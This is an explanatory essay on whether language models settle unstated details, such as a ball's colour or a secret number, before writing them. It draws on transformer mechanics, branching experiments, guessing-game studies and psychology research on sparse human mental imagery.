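# Whether fluent descriptions by language models reflect detailed internal representations

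## How a language model writes a description, and where detail could be held

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people use them to write stories, describe pictures and invent scenes. Their descriptions are usually fluent and often very specific, but this doesn't establish whether the details existed in some form inside the model before the words appeared. Researchers study that question by examining the text a model produces and the numbers it computes while producing it.

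Suppose a user asks a model to imagine that a person walks into a room and knocks a ball off a table, and then to describe the scene. (The scene comes from psychology. Ullman uses it in *The Mind's Lazy Eye* to argue that people form sparse mental images and fill in details on request.) The model describes a red ball, a walnut table and afternoon light, though the user specified no colour, wood or lighting. The ball's colour may have been set as soon as the model had processed the request, or only when the model wrote the word "red".

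The question is what information the model's internal numbers contain and whether the model uses it. An answer would not settle whether language models have experiences, including when they "imagine" a ball.

The details in a description can be stated, implied or unspecified. The request states some of them: there is a person, a ball and a table, and the ball leaves the table. It implies that the ball was on the table beforehand and that the person is in the room when it leaves. The colour of the ball, the material of the table and the time of day are unspecified, since a white ball on a steel table at midnight would also fit the request. The line between implied and unspecified is a bit blurry, because the ball almost certainly lands on the floor, but a dog could catch it. Details can also become stated as the model writes. Once it has written "red ball", red is a stated detail for the rest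 of the text.

### From the request to hidden states

Before the model can process the request, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) reports a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens for its V4 models, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 201,088 for a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Each token corresponds to a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the standard layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

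$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Here $h$ stands for the vectors that enter the layer, one per token. $\mathrm{Attn}$ is attention, explained below, and $\mathrm{MLP}$ is a small network that processes each token position separately. The output vectors at every position and layer are called hidden states, or activations by many authors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each of which takes in a vector of 7,168 numbers per token, so the hidden states for a single token contain roughly 437,000 numbers in total.

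Attention connects the ball to the table. *Sightline* (2026) explains that every other operation in a standard transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) treats each position separately, so only attention moves information from one position to another. At the position of "table", for example, an attention head compares a query vector computed there with key vectors computed at that position and all earlier ones, which gives each position a weight. The head then adds up value vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights, and the sum goes into the hidden state at "table". That hidden state can now carry information about the ball and the person as well as the word itself.

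An attention head reads from its own position and earlier ones, never from later ones, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes. So the hidden states for the user's request are complete before the model writes the first word of its answer, and nothing that follows alters them. Companies use this to save computation by storing the keys and values and looking them up at each step. DeepSeek stores them on disk and reuses them for any later request that opens with the same text.

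Newer models restrict each layer's access to earlier text. In gpt-oss, every other layer can access only the most recent 128 tokens. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed and merges older ones into summary entries, one for every 4 tokens in some layers and one for every 128 in others. Late in a long description, some layers can therefore access only a condensed version of the opening.

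A vision-language model also accepts pictures. A separate network, the image encoder, converts the picture into a series of vectors, and the language model processes these alongside the vectors for words, using the same layers and attention. The colour of a photographed ball can therefore enter the hidden states before any word for it appears in the text.

### From hidden states to the next word

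To produce the next token, the model converts the last layer's vector at the latest position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$ that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The number $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the answer so far is "A person walks in and knocks a", and that at a temperature of 1 the candidates are "red" with 50% and "blue" and "green" with 25% each (invented figures). At a temperature of 0.5, "red" rises to 67%. At 2, it falls to 41%. At zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token, so it always picks "red". Outside researchers cannot always control the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states in its documentation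 that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sets.

The software appends the chosen token to the text, feeds it in as the newest input, and repeats the procedure. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the possible continuations as a tree. Each step offers many possible next tokens, each with its own continuations, and sampling follows a single path.

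Even a small word can change what a model writes next. "Orange" can't come directly after "a", so the article rules out some colours before any colour word appears. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with a larger effect, in which "Billy woke up in a" leads to a story about a summer holiday and "Billy woke up in the" leads to science fiction. If such forks are common, they would suggest that the outcome of a text develops as the sampler draws each token, without a plan.

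A single token also carries very little information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts it at about 15 bits, against 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers. The hidden state's capacity is about 2,700 times larger, but a vector that has room for a ball's colour need not contain one. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) treats whatever the hidden state represented beyond the chosen word as lost when the word is chosen. This seems too strong for the model as a whole. The last layer's output is not passed on, but the keys and values computed at that position remain, and later positions can read them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) builds on this property, which lets attention heads in higher layers recover what an earlier position recorded. The model could in principle use it to carry a colour it has not mentioned from one step to the next.

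### Where "red" could come from

Three places could supply the colour. One is the weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every user and conversation. They carry general knowledge, such as that balls are often red, that walnut is a wood, and that people in stories tend to walk into rooms in the afternoon. Barez and colleagues associate the MLP parts of the layers with retrieving facts, and Ferrando and colleagues describe an interpretation of the same parts as a kind of lookup memory, where some weights detect a pattern in the input and others add the matching content. The weights contain nothing about this particular ball, so if they make red likely whenever a text like this one calls for a ball, red is a default.

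The second place that could hold detail is the hidden states of the current run. These states exist only while the model processes this conversation, or for as long as a company keeps the stored entries, and they could hold facts about this ball in this room.

The last place detail could be held is the text already written, which includes more than the user sees. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a model could note there that the ball is red. That reasoning may later be removed. OpenAI instructs developers who run gpt-oss to remove the reasoning of past turns from the conversation, and its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, shows the same removal in a conversation with its commercial models. Newer models can differ. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports that GPT-5.4 accepted a setting for keeping the reasoning of all turns, while GPT-5.2 returned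 an error.

A model can keep a description consistent using only its weights and the text already written. Suppose the model has written "a red ball", and ten lines later the user asks what rolled under the sofa. The word "red" is still in the input, where attention can reach it. Stories seldom change a ball's colour halfway through, so a model that has learned from stories gives "the red ball" a high probability. None of this requires the ball to have had a colour before the model first wrote "red". Shanahan and colleagues make the same argument about a guessing game, in which a model can give consistent answers about a secret object that it never picked. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a classroom exercise. A consistent description is therefore poor evidence for or against a stored scene, and Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on what the model represents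 internally.

Comparing answers to identical requests is a better way to find out where detail could be held. With fixed weights, the text so far determines the hidden states, the hidden states determine the scores, and chance enters only when the software draws a token. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes this chain and what it implies for hidden choices. If a hundred users send the same request about the ball, the hidden states at the end of that request are the same in all hundred runs. (Rounding can differ slightly between machines; DeepSeek wrote special routines to get bit-for-bit identical results.) Suppose sixty answers then have a red ball and forty a blue one. Because the hidden states at the end of the request were the same in every run, they cannot have contained the difference between the red and blue answers, though they may have contained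 a leaning towards red.

The hidden states at the end of the request are the same in every run, so any colour they hold is a default. A commitment, meaning a value specific to one run that the rest of its text keeps to, can arise only after sampling has made the texts diverge. If one answer opens with a child racing in and another with a tired clerk, the hidden states differ from then on, and a commitment to red in one run and grey in the other could form several words before either colour appears.

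### Three answers to test

The candidate answers differ in how much of the scene the hidden states hold before the words come.

On the detailed-scene view, the hidden states already contain roughly what the description will later include, such as the ball's colour, and the model puts this into words. If so, a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states) should find the colour before the model writes any colour word. Changing the colour in the hidden states from red to blue should change the word. And if a researcher copies the conversation just before the colour word and lets the copies continue separately, nearly all of them should name the same colour. If the copies disagree, someone who holds this view would have to say that the model stores the colour after the point of copying, or that sampling often overrides the stored colour.

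On the sparse-scene view, the hidden states represent a person, a ball, a table and the relations between them, but don't specify the ball's colour until a word has to express it. Red is then an on-demand detail. Copies made before the colour word should produce different colours, roughly in proportion to the probabilities at that step, but the ball should still end up on the floor in all of them. After "red" appears, the hidden states should link it to the ball, so altering that link should change later answers about the ball but not about the table. This is the view that has a human counterpart in Ullman's account.

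On the text-and-defaults view, the hidden states contain no organised record of a scene's objects and their relations. They encode the text so far well enough to predict the next word, and the weights supply what usually comes next in similar texts. Copies should again vary in colour, following the frequencies encoded in the weights. Later mentions of the colour agree with the first because attention retrieves the word "red" from the earlier text.

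The ball's colour can distinguish a detailed scene from a sparse scene or a set of defaults, but it cannot distinguish the last two from each other, because both leave the colour open until the model writes the word. Separating them takes other properties, such as where the ball is after several events when no single sentence gives its location. Copies can also agree when no run has stored anything about its own ball, if the weights make red so likely that 99 answers in 100 have a red ball. Agreement is much stronger evidence of stored detail when the value differs from one starting text to the next and the copies from each text still match.

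The answer may also differ between kinds of detail. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) studies tasks with a small fixed set of possible answers and finds that the model's preference among them settles before the answer begins to appear in the text, even when the answer is wrong. Language models can therefore settle on an answer early. But in those tasks the model was given a definite question from the start, whereas nobody in the ball scene had asked about the colour, so the finding may not apply there.

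## Rich descriptions and sparse images in human imagination

People who hear a detailed description of an imagined scene tend to assume that the speaker had the details in mind beforehand. Spelled out for the ball scene, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The speaker gives specific details that fit together, and gives them without hesitation. The ball is red, and the person who knocks it off the table wears a black shirt and jeans.
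2. The best explanation is that the speaker's mind already represented those details before the speaker described them.
3. So the speaker's mind already represented them.

Anyone can check the opening claim by listening, but the claim about the best explanation needs support. Everyday cases provide some. A man describing the kitchen he is standing in speaks fluently because he can see it, whereas people who make things up often pause or contradict themselves. The main rival explanation is that speakers invent each detail as they need it, so quickly that they don't notice. If people do this routinely, a fluent, detailed description gives little reason to think that the speaker had the details in mind before describing them.

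Psychologists can test whether a rich description reflects a detailed mental image by asking people to describe a scene they imagined and also asking whether a particular detail was in it at all.

### What people leave out of an imagined scene

*Non-commitment in mental imagery* (Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman, 2023) reports five studies with more than 1,800 people. Participants read a short description of a scene and imagined it as vividly as they could. The first study used the ball and the table. Others used different everyday scenes, and Ullman mentions one in which a person walks down a supermarket aisle and puts a piece of fruit in a bag. The researchers then named nine properties, including the ball's colour, the table's shape and the person's height, and participants said whether each had been part of their mental image.

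Scientific American's *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches* reports that 78% of participants in the ball study left out at least two of the nine properties. Most people left out between two and four, and every property was missing from a significant number of images. Bigelow and colleagues call this non-commitment, meaning that the imagined scene has no value for the property, much as a novel may never give the hero's shoe size.

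People tended to leave out the same details. Nearly everyone had settled where the person stood relative to an animal, or how big the piece of fruit was. In the ball scene, most had settled the size of the ball and the shape of the table. Very few had settled the person's clothes, age or build, and many had left out hair colour and height.

The ball's colour is a poor example of a detail people leave out of their mental images, since Discover's *Why your imagination may be leaving out crucial details* reports that a strong majority pictured it. Discover also says that most people pictured the person's gender in the ball scene, while Ullman lists gender among the properties that very few people specified. He was probably describing the second study, which used four other scenes. If so, what people fill in depends a good deal on the scene, as one would expect. Someone who pictures a bride tossing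 a bouquet, for example, is unlikely to leave out the dress.

Because a "no" might have meant only that the person had forgotten or that the image was blurry, the third study added the answers "I don't know", "I don't remember" and "Other". These made up only about 4% of responses, and the pattern of missing properties stayed the same. Two further studies measured vividness with standard questionnaires and people's own ratings of the scene. People with more vivid images specified slightly more properties, but Scientific American describes the association as very weak. Some participants called their image lifelike but had given the ball no colour, while others reported no image at all but said the ball was red.

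### The same clothes, asked about differently

In the last study, the researchers removed the "no" option and asked people to describe each property in their own words. Participants could have written that they hadn't thought about it, but almost nobody did. About 80% of people in the earlier studies had said that the person's clothes were not part of their image, but in this study 99% described them. One participant described a black shirt with a deep neckline, skinny jeans ripped at the cuffs, and white Converse shoes with a red streak along the sole.

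A little arithmetic shows how badly this damages the inference from rich description to rich image. Take the 80% at face value and suppose that it also holds for the people in the last study. Of every 100 people, 20 then had clothes in their image and 80 did not. Since 99 described clothes, at least 79 of the 80 who had none must have described them too. The ratio that measures how strongly a description favours "the clothes were in the image" is therefore at most

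$$\frac{P(\text{description} \mid \text{clothes in image})}{P(\text{description} \mid \text{no clothes in image})} \le \frac{20/20}{79/80} \approx 1.01$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the description is no evidence that the speaker had pictured the clothes. A listener should put the chance that the speaker had pictured them at 20% before hearing the description and about 20.2% afterwards.

Bigelow and colleagues conclude that people form sparse images and confabulate the rest, making up details without realising it. Ullman compares this to people who sincerely give wrong reasons for their own decisions or report false memories as true. He considers confabulation the simplest explanation but grants that the data also fit another. People might form a full image and report it accurately when asked an open question, in which case their "no" answers would be misleading.

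The psychologist and philosopher Jorge Morales, who was not involved in the work, raised a related worry with Scientific American that all the evidence is introspective. The objection is fair, because the argument uses one kind of self-report to discredit another. But if people said "no" simply because the researchers offered them the option, it would be hard to explain why they chose it so often for clothes and almost never for the size of a piece of fruit. Morales suggested checks that don't depend on what people say, such as asking them to picture a lamp and measuring their pupils to see whether they had pictured it switched on.

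The open answers may still describe real images. Nadine Dijkstra, who studies mental imagery at University College London, told Discover that people probably do see the clothes in their mind's eye once someone asks about them. If so, the Converse shoes are part of the image by the time the person describes them, although they were missing a few seconds earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, people who look harder at a real mountain range take in more detail through their eyes, but any detail they add to an imagined one has to come from their beliefs, expectations or memories. On Dijkstra's reading, the describer is accurate about the present image and wrong only about how long the shoes have been in it. The inference fails either way, because it requires the details to have been there before anyone asked.

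### Speckled hens and striped tigers

Philosophers noticed gaps of this kind long before anyone measured them. The puzzle of the speckled hen was originally about how someone can see that a hen is speckled without knowing how many speckles it has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* describes Daniel Dennett's version of a similar puzzle about imagination, the striped tiger. People who picture a tiger usually can't say how many stripes it has, and their images seem to have no definite number. Since any picture of a tiger does have a definite number, Dennett concludes that mental images are not pictures.

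Defenders of picture-like images have questioned both steps. Perhaps the imagined tiger has an exact number of stripes, but the image changes too quickly to count them. And perhaps some real pictures, such as blurry photographs, don't show a definite number either. Dennett's second example was a tall woman in a hat. A photograph that includes her wrists shows whether she is wearing a watch, but a mental image may not. Ned Block and others replied that this treats all pictures as photographs. A stick figure is also a picture, and it can leave out wrists and watches.

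These examples became part of a long dispute over whether mental images represent things as pictures do or as sentences do. In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) defends what he calls a null hypothesis, that reasoning with images uses the same form of representation as any other reasoning and differs only in being about how things look. According to Ullman, Pylyshyn had also used the gaps in images to argue that they cannot have the format of real pictures. Stephen Kosslyn, the best-known defender of picture-like images, and his colleagues replied that people can be just as unsure how many stripes a real tiger has. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) argued more generally that both the similarities and the differences between imagining and seeing fit the picture view.

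Whether a rich description is evidence of a rich image doesn't depend on whether mental images are like pictures or like sentences. A mental image could be a picture and still leave out the clothes, as a stick figure does. Pylyshyn's argument about introspection is more relevant here. People who look at a real scene feel that they take in all of it, yet experiments show that they register very little from a single glance and often miss large changes between two alternating images. He expects people's impressions of their mental images to be an equally poor guide to what the images contain. If he is right, a speaker's conviction that the shirt was black all along adds little evidence that the image was detailed. These impressions also differ among the researchers in the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey in which researchers with vivid imagery tended to favor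 the picture view, while those with fainter imagery tended to favor the sentence view.

Kosslyn's answer about the tiger works for stripes, which are hard to count on a living animal, but much less well for a ball's colour, which anyone watching the ball roll off a table can see. Still, people do miss obvious things in real scenes, and they might likewise form complete images and then fail to notice or remember parts of them. Speaking to Scientific American, Kosslyn proposed testing this by briefly showing people a real scene, asking what they saw, and comparing the results with those of the imagery study. Ullman bet "three nickels" that the gaps in the two studies would have little or nothing to do with each other.

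The follow-up preprint *Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention* reports three experiments with 3,895 people in total. In the first, the properties that people left out of imagined scenes did not correlate with those that people missed in briefly shown pictures. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary inattention explains both. People might still form a full image and forget parts of it in some way peculiar to imagination, but nobody seems to have given an independent reason to think so. The other two experiments examined the order in which people build a scene. Participants started with the main people and objects and their relative positions, then added physical properties, and finally added surface details such as colour and texture. The order stayed the same when the researchers interrupted participants or constrained how they built the scene.

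### A scene that people render only when they need to

Ullman explains this order by comparing the imagination to a video game. To show a person knocking a ball off a table, a designer first sets up objects with sizes, positions and paths of movement, and can leave other properties blank. A separate step, called rendering, then turns the objects into a picture. Ullman proposes that people also keep a physical scene of objects in mind, and render a visual image from it only when they need one. They could then work out where the ball went without rendering anything, and choose a colour when somebody asks. He says that this proposal goes beyond the data and that his co-authors may not agree.

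The proposal fits the finding that people more often imagine definite sizes and positions than definite clothes. It also partly resembles Kosslyn's theory, in which people first generate an image's overall shape, then add details as needed. So a researcher can believe in picture-like images and still expect them to be sparse.

The physical scene may be patchier than the comparison with a game suggests. Arslan and Kominsky (2025), in *Blind spots in the mind's eye*, had people imagine a man who looks out of a window and squints because the sun is in his eyes. A little later, his cat casts a long shadow onto the floor from a windowsill on the opposite side of the room, which would require the sun to be in two places at once. Only 2 of 15 people spotted the problem, even after the researchers told them that the story contained an error. In a second group, 2 of 23 spotted it. None of 17 others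 recognised, on seeing a map of the house, that the text made the sun's position impossible to determine.

Poor memory doesn't explain why people missed the contradiction. In the second experiment, 20 people made no mistakes on a test of what the story had stated, and 18 of them had still missed it. People did better with a story about a couch and a window, in which the contradiction was more obvious, and 7 of 15 noticed it. If readers had built one connected image of the room, the two suns should have been hard to overlook. Arslan and Kominsky suggest that mental images may often consist of loosely connected patches that only seem to form a whole.

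The samples were small, and there were only two stories, each about 200 words long, whereas Bigelow and colleagues used scenes of about a sentence. Both results could be right if people imagine a short scene as a whole but a longer one in separate pieces. Still, the 18 readers with perfect scores show that someone can remember every tested statement in a description without checking whether the statements fit together in space.

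In another experiment, Arslan and Kominsky gave 38 people a riddle. A truck with its headlights off drives towards a brown cow lying on a country road. The street lights are off and there is no moon, yet the driver sees the cow from far away. The answer is that it is daytime. On average, people said they had imagined 54% of nine features of the scene, and nobody had imagined all nine. Time of day was the feature they pictured most often, but about half pictured night, which the text never states. These people had filled in the detail because the wording made it seem natural, and most of them never found the answer. People who imagined more features were no more or less likely to solve the riddle.

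### What carries over to language models

The arithmetic about the clothes applies to anything that produces descriptions. A description is evidence of an earlier representation only if a describer without that representation would probably have failed to give it. Language models rarely fail to give a description, even without such a representation. If asked what the person in the ball scene is wearing, a model can produce an outfit from patterns in its training text, whether or not its hidden states represented any clothes beforehand. So an account of a black shirt and ripped jeans is weak evidence that the model had already represented the outfit, as it is for a person.

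The finding that people's mental images are sparse doesn't readily transfer to language models. Ullman's title calls the mind's eye lazy, meaning that people don't bother to imagine details nobody has asked for. A language model has no obvious counterpart to this laziness, since it runs the same layers for every token regardless of what the scene includes. Its hidden states might hold more of a scene than a person would bother to imagine, but less of the spatial layout, because a model that has learned only from text has never had to navigate a room.

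The method that worked on people is also much less useful for language models. A model offered the answer "No, it was not part of my mental image" may well choose it. But nobody has established that a model has a private image, and its training text includes many remarks by people about what they did and didn't picture. A gap between a model's yes-or-no answers and its free descriptions would therefore show only a difference between two kinds of text. The same caution applies to the mental-imagery tasks that researchers have borrowed from psychology and given to models.

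Percentages of people and percentages of model runs also mean different things. If 20% of people say they pictured the clothes, their images may already have differed from the others' before anyone asked. But when one model is run repeatedly on the same request, its hidden states at the end of the request are identical in every run. If 20 runs in 100 mention a raincoat, those 20 had nothing stored at that point that the other 80 lacked.

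If Dijkstra is right, asking a person about the clothes in their mental image can add clothes to it, and psychologists cannot return the person to the moment before the question. With a model, researchers can read the hidden states from before the question, then ask about the clothes in several copies of the same conversation. They can use the same procedure to study the secret object in a guessing game.

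A person can also keep a blue shirt in mind for several minutes while talking about something else. A language model's main record of such details is its text, including any reasoning that the user doesn't see. If the model noted the shirt's color only in that reasoning and the software then deleted the reasoning, the model could next describe the shirt as green.

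## Whether an unstated detail is settled before the model states it

In twenty questions, one player picks an object, and then the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model in the first player's role doesn't pick an object at the start. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out some objects. If the guesser gives up, the model names one of the objects that remain.

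They describe a way to see this in any chat program that can regenerate the last reply. Suppose the player gives up and the model names a teapot. If the player regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object, such as a bucket, that fits the earlier answers equally well. A model that had settled on the teapot at the start should name it both times. The cognitive scientist Stafford, in *"Yes, and" mode. Understanding language models as improv*, compares the game to improvised theatre. The model only has to open the scene with "I've thought of something", and the object can come later. *Demystifying the oracle* compares the game to a "surprise version" of twenty questions described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which nobody chooses an object at the start and the questions gradually produce one.

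Like the secret object, the colour of the ball in the imagined scene isn't stated in the text, and the model may or may not have fixed it. If anything, a fixed value should be easier to find in the game, because the user asks the model to choose an object, whereas nobody asks it to choose a colour. People given the same freedom often leave such details blank. Shanahan and colleagues give no counts, but other researchers have since run versions of the game with numbers, words and illnesses.

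### How to tell a commitment from a default

Suppose the model is about to write the ball's colour, and the probabilities are 0.5 for red, 0.25 for blue, and 0.125 each for green and white (invented figures). Entropy measures how open the choice is, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c = 0.5\cdot 1 + 0.25\cdot 2 + 0.125\cdot 3 + 0.125\cdot 3 = 1.75$$

If the colour is still open when a researcher copies the conversation at this point, two of the copies, or branches, will both have a red ball with probability 0.5 × 0.5, both have a blue one with probability 0.25 × 0.25, and so on. The total probability that they agree is about 0.34, so agreement between two branches is only weak evidence that the colour was already settled.

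Once the model has written "red" in a branch, nearly all further copies of that branch will keep the ball red, so the entropy is close to zero and the agreement is close to 1. Red is now a commitment in that branch, unsurprisingly, since the word is in the text. It is harder to determine whether a commitment can exist before the model writes the word.

High agreement alone can't answer this, because a strong default also produces it. With probabilities of 0.99 for red and 0.01 for blue, the entropy is only 0.08 bits and two branches agree 98% of the time. To tell a default from a commitment, a researcher has to compare branches of the same run with branches of different runs:

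| Situation before the colour word | Two branches of one run agree | Branches of two different runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Colour still open | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Strong default for red | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Each run committed to its own colour | close to 1 | 0.34 |

The last row holds if the runs commit to colours at the same rates as before, half of them to red and so on. Only a commitment produces a gap between the two columns. The gap is the entropy of the colour over all runs minus the entropy that remains given one run's text so far. It is zero bits for the open colour and for the default, and nearly 1.75 bits for the commitments.

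### What identical text rules out

Identical text produces identical hidden states, and Shkolnikov applies this to a game in which the model secretly chooses a number from 1 to 10. A researcher runs the game several times at a temperature of zero up to the final question, which asks for the number, so that every run has the same text. Only the model's reply to that question is sampled. If some runs then give 3 and others 7 or 9, no run had a number of its own before that reply.

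The argument requires no access to the hidden states. It doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so it applies as much to this year's models as to those of 2023. But it rules out less than it might seem to.

One possibility is that all the runs share a choice, such as a 7 that is in the hidden states every time anyone sends this request. By the definitions used here, that 7 is a default, but the model would still have settled it before stating it. If the model used it to answer the final question, every answer would be 7, so varied answers are evidence against a shared choice. They don't rule one out, because the model could have the 7 in its hidden states and produce its answer in some other way.

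The argument also stops applying once sampling has made the texts differ, but there still can't be more different secret numbers than different texts. If the model acknowledges the request with "Done!" in some runs and "Okay, I have one" in others, there can be at most two secret numbers, whereas a person might choose from ten. Ten sampled yes-or-no answers allow up to 1,024 different texts, which is enough for all ten numbers. So the argument is strongest just after the request and gets weaker as the model writes more.

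### Guessing a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After an acknowledgement with the same wording each time, they asked whether the number was 1. In separate runs they asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 runs for each number. If a model picks a number and answers truthfully, the probabilities of "yes" have to add up to 1, however much it favours some numbers over others:

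$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{is it } i\text{?}) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{number} = i) = 1$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was within 0.05 of zero. These models answered no to almost every number, including whichever one they had supposedly chosen. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were in effect estimating how likely a guess is to be right, and a guess at a number from 1 to 10 is usually wrong. The totals for the other six ranged from 0.205 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 1.195 for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

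A total near 1 doesn't show that a model picked a number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, mostly because it answered "yes" to 7 in about 60% of runs. At a lower temperature of 0.1, it did so in about 90% of runs, and the total was 0.985. This looks like a default answer, and a model that always said "yes" to 7 and "no" to everything else would pass the test perfectly. The same version of GPT-4o failed badly when the range changed, so its pass with ten numbers was probably luck. With numbers from 1 to 3, the total was 2.18, which means it said "yes" to each number about 73% of the time on average. With numbers from 1 to 20, the total was 0.08.

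Huang and colleagues also asked models to secretly pick an everyday object and answer up to 250 random comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. They counted the questions until no object on their list of 60 could fit all the answers. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and reached the end without a contradiction in 13.5% of games. GPT-4o mini lasted 41 and never reached the end. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the lack of a stored object, but ordinary error could also explain them. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when the prompt stated the object at every step and gave the correct rankings by weight, size and so on. Most of the contradictions therefore need an explanation other than a missing object, and the game is weak evidence of whether the model had picked one.

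### Asking for the secret after every turn

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked a model's secret choice through a whole guessing game. They gave the model ten candidates, either numbers between 0 and 99 or named things, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then asked yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers asked the first model which candidate it had selected, using a separate branch of the conversation so that the question didn't become part of the game. Their "drift rate" is the share of turns at which the model's answer changed.

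| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

The rates run from 11% to 100%, a wider range than the "16.77% to over 50%" in the paper's introduction. In nearly all games, the named candidate changed at least once. Checking the answers for contradictions would not have revealed this. In GPT-4o's number games, for example, another model checked the answers and found no contradictions.

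Luo and colleagues interpret the candidate the model names as its internal belief, and conclude that this belief drifts. Shkolnikov disputes this in a September 2026 preprint. The question about the secret adds words to the text, and the model computes new hidden states from them before it answers. The answer therefore shows which candidate the model favours after the question, and there may have been no earlier belief to drift.

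To test this, he gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". His software inserted the "DONE", so every run of a game had the same text. It then computed the probability of each possible answer directly instead of sampling. When a later question asked which option they had chosen, the models spread the probability over the ten options. When the prompt also stated that the secret choice was index 8, that index received about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift fell to almost zero. When he sampled an option and added it to the text, later answers matched it in about 99% of branches.

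Shkolnikov's criticism of the word "drift" seems right, since one would expect a model with no secret to change its answer. As the yes-or-no replies rule out candidates, such a model has to move to one that still fits. His positive result is less informative. He concludes that the models can reliably retain a hidden choice when one exists, but the choice was written in the model's input, where attention could reach it, and was hidden only from the other player. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can keep a choice that isn't written down.

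The argument from identical text leaves open that all runs share a choice. Luo and colleagues' data are still useful for testing this, though they don't use them that way. If the hidden states had contained a fixed candidate from the start, and the model had used it to answer the question, the named candidate would have stayed the same throughout the game. It usually changed, and chance in the replies of the models that held the secret can't explain the changes, because the temperature was set to zero for most of those models. So either there was no shared choice or the model's answers didn't depend on it.

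Luo and colleagues also tried to remove the drift by training Qwen-2.5-14B further on 1,009 example games. One version of the training pushed the model's probabilities at each later turn towards those at the first. This cut the drift rate from 37% to 14%, though the named candidate still changed at least once in 95% of games. Training only on the correct form of the answers left the drift rate at 32%. The improvement doesn't show that the model learned to store a choice, because a model that named the first candidate on the list in every game would also have no drift.

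### Hangman

In hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that a model cannot host this game properly if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose the board shows six blanks, the secret word could be "planet" or "puzzle", and the player guesses T. The host must put a T in the last blank if the word is "planet", or say there is no T if it is "puzzle". But the model's input is the same in both cases, so its probabilities for the two replies are the same in both cases too, and they can't be right for both words.

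The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same conversation. This is true of a person, who might think of a different word each time. The proof doesn't apply to a model that uses "planet" by default in every game, since that model could answer every guess correctly without storing anything about the current game, and a new player couldn't know the word. The proof therefore rules out only a secret word that varies between games while the text stays the same, which the argument from identical text also rules out.

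To test this, the researchers played four turns of hangman with a model and then branched the conversation. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, chosen from the revealed word and four other words that fitted the board. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and denied the rest. They ran 50 games for each of four models, two from the gpt-oss family and two from Qwen3, and deleted the models' reasoning after every turn.

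The models passed between 2% and 12% of games. When they failed, the larger gpt-oss model often confirmed several words, while the smaller one tended to deny all of them. Branching earlier or later made little difference for the larger model, which passed 8% to 18% of games.

In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. Pass rates ranged from 2% to 26%. Adding software that stores and retrieves parts of the conversation mostly didn't help in either task, as one would expect if the secret was never in the conversation. However, the larger gpt-oss model passed the diagnosis task half the time with a memory system called Mem0. This may be because it defaulted to one illness. When the researchers asked for the secret illness, it very often named sarcoidosis, and a model that produces the same illness every time can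 pass without storing anything. In hangman, its most common word was "planet", and the smaller gpt-oss model's was "python".

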